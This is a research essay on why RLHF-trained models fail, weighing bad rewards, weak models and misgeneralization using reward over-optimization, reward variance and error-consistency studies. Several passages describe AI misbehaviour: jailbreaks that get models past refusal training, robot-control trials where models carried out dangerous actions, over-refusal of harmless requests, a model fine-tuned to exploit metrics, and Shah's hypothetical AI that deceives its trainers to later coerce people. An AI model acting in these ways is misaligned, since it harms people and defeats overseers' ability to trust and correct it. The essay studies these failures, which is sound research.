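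Lambert distinguishes over-optimization, in which training relies too heavily on an external signal, from overfitting, in which a model learns from data too narrow for the conditions in which it will be tested. The two can occur together, but testing a reward model on held-out comparisons checks only for overfitting.

Reward model errors matter most near the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case in which a response's score depends only on its quality, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the exact solution, 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores when β = 0.1, and 99% when β = 0.02. When the reward model misranked the best responses, results looked acceptable at low KL divergence, but the policy's win rate against the starting policy collapsed as the divergence grew. A reward model that ranked the best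 10% correctly and misgraded all the others soon came close to the best possible result. The accuracy figures for InstructGPT's reward models cover ordinary comparisons, so they give little indication of how well those models ranked the best responses.

Even a small error in the reward can do harm if the reward also leaves something out. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved that when two responses are nearly tied for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal policy switch from one to the other. The switch is harmless if the responses are equally good. But a reward that measures only fluency and relevance might score the true and false explanations of summer almost equally, and a slight preference for longer answers would then determine which one the policy gives. Xu also proved that rewarding randomness in the policy's choices makes the switch gradual, though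 the policy then earns less reward.

A feature's relation to quality can also change between training and use. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part. In its simplest example, the reward predicts acceptable responses well in the training data, but optimizing it lowers the share of truly acceptable responses.

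Optimization can exploit a reward model's errors even when the raters are unbiased. It selects for chance errors, which arise when the reward model is fitted to too few comparisons, as readily as for a preference that all raters share. Chance errors belong to the capability explanation, because the reward explanation, strictly defined, covers only errors that would remain no matter how many comparisons the developer collected in the same way.

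### Predictions of the reward explanation

If the reward is at fault, the most direct prediction is that the reward model will score the bad response above the good one. This applies only to the reward model that trained the policy, since a newer or better judge may rank the two correctly.

The failures should also be systematic. A policy rewarded for apologizing will apologize in response to many unrelated prompts, and one rewarded for length will write too much about everything. Scarce feedback can cause consistent failures too, as the previous section explained, but those should change when the model is retrained on a fresh batch of comparisons. Failures caused by the raters' tastes or the instructions they received should persist.

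If the reward signal is wrong, failures should grow with optimization pressure, whether the developer weakens the KL penalty, trains for longer or takes the best of more samples. The prediction is confirmed if quality itself falls or a particular bad response becomes more common. A widening gap between proxy reward and quality is not enough, because the gap also widens in the harmless normal example, by one point for every two points of score.

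Lastly, a stronger policy trained against the same reward should still show these failures, and Wang and colleagues expect it to do worse. They argue that a single score compresses many aspects of quality, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same reward, and that a more capable policy finds more ways to earn the reward without doing the work. This is their sharpest disagreement with Christiano, who expected failures to shrink as models got smarter. The prediction applies only while the reward stays fixed. If the developer also builds a larger reward model or hires more careful raters, an improvement would fit either explanation.

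### The KL penalty and early stopping

Developers know about over-optimization, so they penalize KL divergence, watch for signs of trouble and stop training early. If they always stop before quality begins to fall, over-optimization cannot explain the failures of the models they release. Karpathy himself judged RLHF a net benefit despite its faults.

This objection is strongest for rare, bizarre responses. In the apology example, going from 0.1% apologies to 96% moves the policy about 6.4 nats from its starting point on that prompt. A developer who allows only half a nat holds apologies to about 13%. The limit has to be tight, because 3 nats would let apologies make up more than half of the responses.

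It works much less well against a mistake that the starting policy already makes often. In the summer question, the policy starts out giving the wrong answer 30% of the time, and raising that to 96% takes only about 1 nat of KL divergence. The reward ranks the two answers the wrong way round from the start, so every step of training on that prompt makes the policy worse, and the penalty and early stopping can only limit how much worse it gets.

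*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, calling the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not correct it. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs have dropped the penalty. One run took its reward from fixed rules instead of a model of people's preferences, and reasoning performance kept improving. That fits the reward explanation, since a reward that is harder to exploit should tolerate more optimization.

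The right strength for the penalty is also hard to find. *ARMOR* (2026) examined the phase of long training runs in which over-optimization sets in, and penalized movement away from the best policy found so far. Ordinary penalties failed to contain the over-optimization, while a very strong one (β = 1.0) penalized helpful and harmful changes to the policy alike.

Stopping training at the right moment requires a measure of true quality, because the proxy reward is still rising when quality peaks. Developers can hire new raters to measure quality, but if those raters share the misconception about summer, their ratings will keep rising too. The peak is also an average over prompts, so stopping there means training too little for some prompts and too much for others.

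Early stopping should therefore change which failures remain in released models. Strings of "the the the" should be rare, because the starting policy was unlikely to produce them and developers notice them. The remaining failures should be plausible responses, such as flattery and confident errors, that the starting policy already wrote fairly often and that received slightly higher rewards.

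## The case that the choice between the two is incomplete

Models trained to refuse requests for help with violent crime still comply when users phrase the requests in unusual ways. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that a bad reward cannot be the cause, since no annotator rewarded the harmful answers. Lack of ability also seems an unlikely cause, since current models can usually explain what is wrong with such answers.

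The generalization explanation is that the policy learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. Suppose training rewards a policy for refusing 10,000 harmful requests, all phrased in ordinary ways. The policy might learn to refuse requests that would cause serious harm, or it might learn to refuse requests that resemble those 10,000. Both rules produce the same refusals in training, so even a perfect reward cannot favor the intended one. Which rule the policy learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one rule over others that fit equally well. A policy that explains the seasons correctly unless the user assumes a wrong answer fails in the same way.

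### The two causes in *Jailbroken*

The idea that refusal training generalizes too narrowly draws heavily on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with one of the 32 and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model.

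Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, one of which they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand and answer many kinds of input that it was never trained to refuse.

They called the other cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The exact solution to the penalized objective shows how a policy can comply even when refusal earns a higher reward. Suppose the starting policy complies with some prompt 9,999 times in 10,000. To make refusal as likely as compliance, the reward for refusal must be higher by β · log(9,999), or about 9.2β. If β = 1 and the reward for refusal is only 5 points higher, the policy still complies 98.5% of the time.

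Competing objectives can cause failures even on training prompts that the reward model ranks correctly, so they are not really a problem of generalization. A policy that optimized its objective perfectly would still comply, so the fault is in what the developers chose to optimize, which is closer to the reward explanation.

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would remove neither cause. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same conflict, and safety training has to cover the additional kinds of input it understands. GPT-4 could follow some unusual inputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and it refused them less often than plain requests. Scale did help against several attacks, which worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. All three models were proprietary, so the researchers could not inspect the training data and had only indirect evidence for their account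 of the causes.

### Refusal in 2025 and 2026

According to the 2026 forum post, users still break newly released models within a couple of days. Training models to refuse more can also make them refuse harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared safety training methods on several open reasoning models. One existing method reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones, while another refused most harmful requests but also many harmless ones. The paper's proposed method struck a better balance, though it still refused some harmless requests.

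*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behavior varied more between model families than between the sizes and generations of one family. Larger models had fewer extreme failures but still behaved like the rest of their family. The paper infers that developers' safety objectives probably matter more than scale. That inference agrees with Wei and colleagues about scale, but also fits the reward explanation, because different developers reward different things.

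Some of the best recent evidence involves little or no trickery. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

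Poor vision accounts for part of the drop. In the physical trials, the most common fault was misidentifying an object, which is a capability failure. But in simulation, telling the models what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate. The models refused to put a screwdriver into a toaster in 53 of 70 samples when they were given the list of objects and asked in text for a plan, but they never refused when they had the same list and control of the robot.

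Even these cases may occur because the danger does not enter a model's reasoning while it is controlling a robot, rather than because the model generalized a rule badly. Models complied with the burner task in 174 physical runs without ever mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these hazards in text.

Another task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the table held a loaf and a baby doll. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample. When it controlled the simulated robot with the same list of objects, it named the doll as the target and tried to stab it in every trial. Because the model recognized the object and understood the action, Sun and colleagues see evidence that its alignment did not generalize. But stabbing a doll injures nobody, and both Claude models agreed to every ordinary text request to do it, so it is unclear what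 a correct reward would have been. Each task also had only one wording.

One reader of the forum post raised a different objection, that many jailbreaks work by lying to the model about the circumstances. If the lie were true, complying might be the right choice, so a model that believes it may have learned the moral rule and just be gullible. More capable models should be harder to fool, so weak capability would explain these cases after all. The objection doesn't cover jailbreaks that don't involve a lie.

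### A patch over a capability that remains

In the December 2022 discussion where Hilton explained made-up answers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, suggested why refusals might be so narrow. A network has to learn complicated, general abilities to predict internet text, and many of its other functions come to depend on them. Removing such an ability would take extensive changes, so training is likely to first produce a much simpler patch that amounts to "don't use the ability here." Yudkowsky added that nobody could check this because nobody understood the inside of a network well enough.

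The participant whose question had started the discussion agreed that patches were easier, and noted that people who learn to avoid a subject can still think about it. But patches seemed to the participant to work less well in ChatGPT than in people. The participant wondered whether models had seen too little data about what to refuse, which is the capability explanation. Yudkowsky replied that a request phrased in a new way may not pass through the part of the network where the patch is. If so, training on more examples of the usual request would make the model refuse that request more reliably, but would not extend the refusal to new phrasings.

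Claude v1.3 showed something like this pattern. Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained it against one well-known type of attack. The model resisted every attack of that type they tried, and even refused a harmless request in the same style, but other types of attack still worked.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) looked inside networks fine-tuned on artificial tasks, which were designed to make the underlying abilities trackable. Fine-tuning rarely changed those abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem lost, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought it back. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) cites similar findings for language models, including one that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

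If safety training only hides an ability, a model that never acquired that ability should be much harder to make harmful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a test of this. Researchers limited what a 6.9-billion-parameter model could learn about dangerous biology in pretraining, and the model then withstood 10,000 steps of training meant to teach it the missing material.

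Other results complicate the conjecture. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which fine-tuning added new abilities, so its effects are not always superficial. The narrowness may also come partly from the training examples. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter model and linked its fragile refusals to training data in which refusals began in similar ways. More varied openings made the refusals harder to remove. If that holds for larger models, developers can make refusals more robust without a more capable model or a different reward.

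### The reward model can be the weak model

Christiano blamed the failures of 2023 mostly on "models" that failed to predict which responses a human would rate highly. This could describe either the policy or the reward model in an RLHF system. The policy fails in this way when it writes response B, the well-written wrong explanation of summer, even though raters prefer response A, the correct one, and the reward model scores A higher. The reward model fails when it scores B above A even though raters chose A. The reward model is trained to predict ratings, so when it predicts them badly, the policy trains on a wrong reward. The reward model's lack of ability or data then counts as evidence for both weak models and bad reward signals.

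Suppose a developer traces 100 bad answers to their causes. In 30 cases, raters preferred the bad answer. In 50, raters preferred a better answer but the reward model scored the bad one higher. In the other 20, raters and the reward model both favored the better answer, but the policy wrote the bad one. Someone who blames weak models can count the 50 reward model errors and reach 70 failures, while someone who blames the reward can count the same 50 and reach 80. They may agree on every fact and differ only over how to classify those 50.

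The strict definition of the reward explanation settles some of those 50, because it excludes errors that more comparisons would fix. But a reward model may be too small to learn what the comparisons show. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than the largest policy it trained, and it might have missed a distinction that a bigger one would have learned from the same data. More comparisons would not fix that error, so it counts as a reward failure under the strict definition, but a larger model would fix it, as Christiano predicted.

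The policy and the reward model also tend to share weaknesses, because developers usually build both from the same pretrained language model. If that model learned nothing about the tilt of the Earth's axis in pretraining, the policy cannot explain the tilt and the reward model cannot recognize a correct explanation. A better pretrained model improves both, so developers cannot tell from the improvement which one had been limiting the system.

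In direct preference optimization (DPO), one model does both jobs. Rearranging the exact solution gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

so the trained policy implies a score for every response. If it wrongly favors B, one can call it a weak policy or a wrong reward, and the two descriptions refer to the same weights.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

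Some failures depend on how the policy and the reward model fit together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still teach the policy almost nothing in the time available. What matters is the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's likely responses are:

Var = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

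where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reward variance depends on the gaps between them.

We can add a third response, a string of gibberish, to the summer question and compare two invented reward models, P and Q, that both give scores from −1 to 1.

| Response | Starting probability | Score from P | Score from Q |
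|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (well written but wrong) | 30% | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Gibberish | one in a million | −1.00 | 0.00 |

If B is better than gibberish, P ranks all three correctly and Q gets one of the three pairs wrong. Now treat the policy as having one adjustable weight for each response. The gradient for a response, which determines how fast training changes its weight, is

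π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − r̄ )

where r̄ is the policy's average score. For A, that is 0.7 × (1 − 0.997) = 0.0021 under P and 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42 under Q. Without a KL penalty, training with P would need about 200 times as many small steps to make A equally common. The penalty makes P even less useful. With β = 0.1, unlimited training on P would raise A's share from 70% to only 72%, while Q would raise it to nearly 100%.

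Almost all of P's scale separates sensible answers from gibberish that the policy hardly ever writes. The developer could multiply P's scores by 200, but the same multiplier would have to apply to every other prompt, including those where the gaps are already wide. P would do very well in best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking. With four samples, the selected answer would be A 99% of the time.

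Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the reward under the starting policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise quality, as well as the proxy reward.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a stronger reward model's scores to stand in for true quality. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, with reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. Quality rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with the other five. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these reward models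 worked better than training directly on the stronger model's scores.

The advantage of a less accurate reward does not last. Razin and colleagues found that, with longer training, quality leveled off sooner and could fall, as the reward explanation predicts. Low reward variance can explain why a fault in the starting policy survives training, but not why flattery or any other fault becomes more common.

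Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so how well a reward model works depends on the policy it is used to train. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, even when the two policies start at the same average quality. For example, a reward model that gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else will improve a policy that sometimes writes that response but do almost nothing for one that never does. Replacing either the policy or the reward model could fix the problem, and a developer would blame whichever one they replaced.

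### A reward model that misjudges its own policy

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses it scores. One reward model in that experiment was trained only on comparisons of responses from models other than the policy it was meant to train. It ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy itself.

*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch. The researchers built policies and reward models of varying quality from a 7-billion-parameter model and combined them in RLHF. Better policies and reward models gave better results up to a point, after which improving either one brought no further gain. When tested separately, the policies answered the training prompts well, and the reward models could tell good answers from worse ones in the existing data. But when people compared two policies' responses to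 1,000 prompts, the best reward model disagreed with them in 35% to 40% of cases.

Two baselines help interpret that figure. Guessing would give 50%, and InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another 27% of the time, though on different material. So a good part of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement among people.

Lu and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence. They removed the prompts on which the reward model had misjudged the policy's responses, then repeated the training from the same two starting models. The results improved, although the policy had less to train on. The reward had been wrong on those prompts, as the reward explanation requires, but it was wrong about this policy's responses. Lu and colleagues also report that larger models did not remove the mismatch. When the mismatch arises because raters never compared responses like the policy's, the natural remedy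 is to collect those comparisons.

### Shah's quiz

Perhaps failures should not be sorted by cause at all. Alignment researchers often use a related distinction between outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means that the training signal fails to capture what people want, as in the reward explanation. Inner misalignment means that the signal was adequate but the policy learned to pursue something else, which is close to the generalization explanation. In January 2023, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued that sorting failures this way is often confused.

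Shah gave a quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one scenario, an AI system writes changes to software, and programmers reward it when a change is useful, judging correctly throughout training. After release, the system builds farms where people are forced to spend all day approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In another scenario, the same things happen, but the system had planned the farms all along. It realized it was in training and wrote useful changes to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But this version only adds detail to the first, so if it is clearly inner misalignment, the first cannot be clearly outer misalignment.

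Shah considered several ways to make the terms precise. One is to ask whether the bad behavior would have earned a high reward, but nobody knows how the programmers would have judged a situation that never came up in training. Another is to ask whether the feedback in training was good, but that depends on whether "good" means rewarding the right outputs or rewarding those produced for the right reasons. A third is to look for the root cause, but often there isn't a single one. Shah accepted that simple cases fit clearly into one category or the other, but thought most real cases would be mixtures.

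One reader defended the distinction, arguing that if rewards depend only on behavior, both scenarios are inner misalignment because training never rewarded a bad action. Shah agreed that this definition was coherent but asked how many pieces of bad feedback it would take before a failure counted as outer misalignment.

Shah's objection to the choice between weak models and bad rewards is weaker when a failure occurs on prompts like those used in training. If a policy learned to flatter, the developer can check how raters and the reward model judged flattering answers instead of guessing how they would have judged them. The objection is stronger for unfamiliar prompts. A reward model can score any response afterward, but as another reader pointed out, a score that training never used cannot have shaped the policy. The problem of mixtures applies to both kinds of prompts, as the 50 disputed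 cases show.

A more useful question, which Richard Ngo proposed in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), is how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehavior. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the rewards were mainly responsible, but if the policy would have misbehaved under almost any rewards, its inductive biases were mainly responsible.

The same question applies to other changes, such as a larger policy, a larger reward model, more comparisons or more varied prompts. The policy that gives in when a user assumes the wrong cause of summer was trained on correct rewards, so correcting rewards would not prevent the failure, but adding prompts with false premises might.

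This question avoids part of Shah's objection because it allows a failure to have more than one cause. Several changes may each be enough, or only a combination may work. It also concerns training runs that a developer could carry out, at least on a small scale.

The answer still depends on which changes count as realistic. With enough new prompts and perfect rewards, a developer could prevent almost any particular failure, so almost every failure could be blamed on scarce feedback. Ngo noted that the boundary also moves as methods improve. Today's rewards depend on what a model does. If developers learn to reward its internal processes too, they could penalize the system in Shah's quiz for planning the farms. Its failure, which no reward could have prevented in 2022, would then count as a failure to give the right reward.

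## How to tell a weak policy from a bad reward

Ngo asked how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent a failure. Answering this properly requires retraining, which is expensive. A developer can first narrow down the answer by comparing the trained policy with the best policy that training could have produced and checking the reward each receives.

### Splitting the loss in quality

Let Q(π) be the average true quality of a policy's responses and R(π) their average proxy reward. If π\* is the best attainable policy and π̂ is the trained one, the loss in quality is

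Q(π\*) − Q(π̂) = [ Q(π\*) − R(π\*) ] + [ R(π\*) − R(π̂) ] + [ R(π̂) − Q(π̂) ]

The first bracket is how much the reward undervalues the best policy, the second is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy in proxy reward, and the third is how much the reward overvalues the trained policy. The equation holds for any reward because the R terms cancel. Theorists use the same split to prove limits on how much quality RLHF can lose. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) gives one such proof, which uses the fact that the second bracket cannot be positive if the trained policy is optimal for the proxy.

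Two invented cases show how the same loss can have different causes.

| Case | Best policy | Trained policy | Undervaluation | Shortfall | Overvaluation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reward | quality 10, proxy 8 | quality 6, proxy 9 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Weak policy | quality 10, proxy 10 | quality 6, proxy 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Users would notice the same drop in quality whether the reward is bad or the policy is weak. If the reward is bad, the trained policy already earns more proxy reward than the best policy would, so better optimization won't help. When the policy is weak, the reward correctly gives the best policy a higher score, but training has failed to reach the responses that earn it.

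The undervaluation and the overvaluation are meaningful only when added together. Preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, so a developer could add 5 to every proxy score in the bad-reward case without changing what the policy learns. The undervaluation would become −3 and the overvaluation 8, but their sum would still be 5 and the shortfall would still be −1. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) avoids this problem because it bounds the loss by how far the reward model can misjudge the difference in quality between two responses, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference between any two of them.

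A change of scale distorts the results more. If the developer halves every proxy score in the weak-policy case, the undervaluation becomes 5, the shortfall 2 and the overvaluation −3. The reward now seems to cause half the loss, although it still ranks everything perfectly. Quality and proxy reward therefore need a common scale. The developer can, for example, fit both with the Bradley–Terry model, so that a 1-point lead on either scale means a 73% chance of being preferred. This is still imperfect, because raters who agree more with one another produce wider gaps between scores. But the sign of the shortfall doesn't depend on the scale, so a negative shortfall always means that the reward scores the trained policy above the best one.

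A positive shortfall is harder to interpret, because the KL penalty can cause one. In the summer question, if 60% of raters pick the correct response A and β = 1, the policy that exactly maximizes the training objective still writes the wrong response B 22% of the time. Its average proxy reward is therefore 0.09 points lower than that of a policy that always writes A. Subtracting the penalty from both policies' rewards before comparing them removes this false sign of weakness.

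Averaging across prompts can also hide the cause. If half the prompts resemble the bad-reward case and half the weak-policy case, the three terms average 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the negative shortfall no longer appears. It is better to calculate the split separately for each kind of prompt.

The result also depends on which policies count as attainable. If a model learned nothing about the tilt of the Earth's axis in pretraining, even the best policy that RLHF could make from it would get the summer question wrong, so measuring against that policy would give a loss of zero. The missing knowledge would add to the loss if we measured against the best policy that a stronger model could become.

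A policy that learned the wrong rule, as in the generalization explanation, can produce the same numbers as a weak policy. On unfamiliar prompts, it may fall short even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly when the developer checks afterward. The developer can tell the two apart by also calculating the split on training prompts, where only the weak policy should fall short.

### Five tests

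Most developers don't know the best attainable policy, so they need tests that work without that knowledge. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) warned that people too easily assume the reward model, the policy and the evaluation improve together. It recommended holding some parts fixed while studying another, because otherwise their effects get mixed together. The first two tests in the table do this.

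| Test | Capability explanation | Reward explanation | Generalization explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the policy, keep the reward fixed | Failures become rarer | Failures persist or become more common | No firm prediction, since a larger model may learn a different rule |
| Improve the reward, keep the policy fixed | Little change if the policy was the weak part | Failures become rarer | Little change without new kinds of prompts |
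| Compare proxy scores with careful human scores for the failing and the correct response | Both favor the correct response | The proxy favors the failing response, people the correct one | Both favor the correct response on training prompts |
| Ask the model whether its output was wanted | It often does not know | It can know and fail anyway | It can know, at least when the question has a familiar form |
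| Check whether errors repeat in one direction or scatter | They scatter | They repeat in the direction the reward favors | They repeat on particular kinds of prompts |

The capability column applies when the policy is the weak part. A reward model that is too small or was trained on too few comparisons will produce results like those in the reward column. Distinguishing this fault from rater bias requires a larger reward model or a new batch of comparisons.

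The capability and reward explanations differ most in what they predict when the policy is made larger, and the next section reports experiments of this kind. Improving the reward is a less clean test. Razin and colleagues showed that a policy learns faster when the reward has wider gaps between the scores of likely responses, so the policy may improve under a new reward even if the old one ranked every response correctly.

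Comparing scores is the easiest test to run because it requires no training. If the reward model scores B above A and careful raters prefer A, the reward was wrong about that pair. The raters need some advantage over those who supplied the preference data, such as more time, reference works or knowledge of astronomy. The test is better at detecting a bad reward than at ruling one out, because a reward model that scores A only slightly above B passes, though the policy may learn almost nothing from it.

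Researchers can test whether a model knows what people want by asking it. If it gives a flattering answer and then says that people didn't want that answer, it did not lack that knowledge. But training also affects how a model answers such questions, and recognizing a bad answer can be easier than writing a good one. A later section reports how models respond to these questions.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

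Hägele and colleagues have developed the last test furthest. They split a model's error into bias², which measures how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how far its individual answers are from the typical one. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its answers only scatter around the correct one.

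Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, up to 5,700 general-knowledge questions and 500 programming tasks. Errors scattered more when the models reasoned longer. Because the models might reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors scattered much more.

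They also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, so averaging 32 answers left about a thirty-second of it. This suggests that developers can check a failure by taking the most common of many answers. If the failure disappears, the right answer was already the policy's most likely one, but the policy didn't give it reliably.

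A failure that remains after averaging is harder to diagnose, because this bias can come from the model or the reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from the intended one. Only the second is a fault in the reward. If the training objective was essentially right for their tasks, as they believed, all the bias they found came from the models.

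In one experiment in Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper, the training target was correct by construction. Researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias, or systematic error, fell faster than their variance. The smaller networks eventually could no longer follow the algorithm's path and stopped making progress, so their errors were more systematic even though nothing had rewarded a wrong answer. The forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias that reflects what a model is inclined to do. This objection is decisive for telling weak policies from bad rewards, because a model may repeat an error that it is unable to avoid.

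Missing or mistaken knowledge can have the same effect in full-sized language models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, looking for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data, or biases from supervised training, as possible causes. Misconceptions absorbed from the same web pages probably explain only some of these errors, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on just 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Repeated errors would mislead anyone who relied on two of the tests in the table, because they recur and persist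 in larger models, as the reward explanation predicts, but may come from what the models learned before RLHF.

Varied answers are also an unreliable sign of a weak policy. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. They cite a study that made models choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so some of the earlier variation may have come from indifference. Hägele and colleagues show that Claude Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected switches between two options in almost every sample. This could be because the model is confused or because the question has no single clear reading.

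To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had clear-cut answers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and an AI judge grouped the answers into positions that contradicted one another. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question, weighted by how often each position occurred. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Another version, trained on examples of exploiting a metric instead of doing the work, was also among the least consistent.

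Bad training examples can produce inconsistent failures. This evidence is indirect, because these models learned from demonstrations rather than from a reward, and the data were unusually narrow. Both models also lost ability, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Their scores on a school mathematics test fell from 94% to 78% and 74%. In a separate pair of models fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency.

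### What the ratio hides

Graham and colleagues also recalculated Hägele and colleagues' results and found a problem with the ratio. Suppose a model answers a question correctly eight times out of nine. Its typical answer is correct, so its bias is zero. The one mistake counts entirely as variance, and error-incoherence is 1.0. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct one once, error-incoherence is only 0.125.

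Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise as the model improves. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five of ten questions and gets the other five right 80% of the time. If each wrong answer counts as 1, its expected error is 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6, of which 1 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.17. A larger model gets one question wrong every time and the other nine right 90% of the time. Its expected error is 1.9, of which 0.9 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.47. That is nearly three times the small model's score, even though the larger model is more accurate and more consistent.

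On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the ratio was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two answers to the same question differ. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. This undermines the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions. It is less of a problem for using the ratio to diagnose failures, because the ratio roughly measures what share of the remaining errors repeat, which is what an investigator wants to know.

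*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would scatter more because of the questions, whatever model was answering them.

In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the researchers said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another defended the paper but apologized for the hastily written blog post that accompanied it. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of longer reasoning the most robust finding and the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. They also say that the method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct option or a set of software tests, which flattery lacks.

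Hägele and colleagues also sample one trained model repeatedly, whereas the standard method in statistics is to retrain the model on new data. They would therefore count chance errors from scarce feedback as bias.

### When another model defines quality

The three-term split and several of the tests depend on knowing true quality. People can judge a few hundred responses carefully, but an experiment may need scores for hundreds of thousands, so most researchers use a reference reward instead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters and picks the better response in each pair. A smaller proxy reward model is trained on those choices, the policy is trained on the proxy's scores, and the gold model then scores the policy's responses. The proxy is smaller to imitate a limit of real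 reward models, which presumably can't fully capture human preferences because those are too complex.

This arrangement makes the loss in quality easy to measure, but it can only show what happens when a reward model learns the wrong thing from correct labels. The gold model's choices are correct by definition, so the experiment cannot include wrong labels, such as those caused by a misconception that raters share. The gold model also has unintended flaws. If the proxy comes from the same pretrained model and shares those flaws, a policy that exploits them will seem to have improved.

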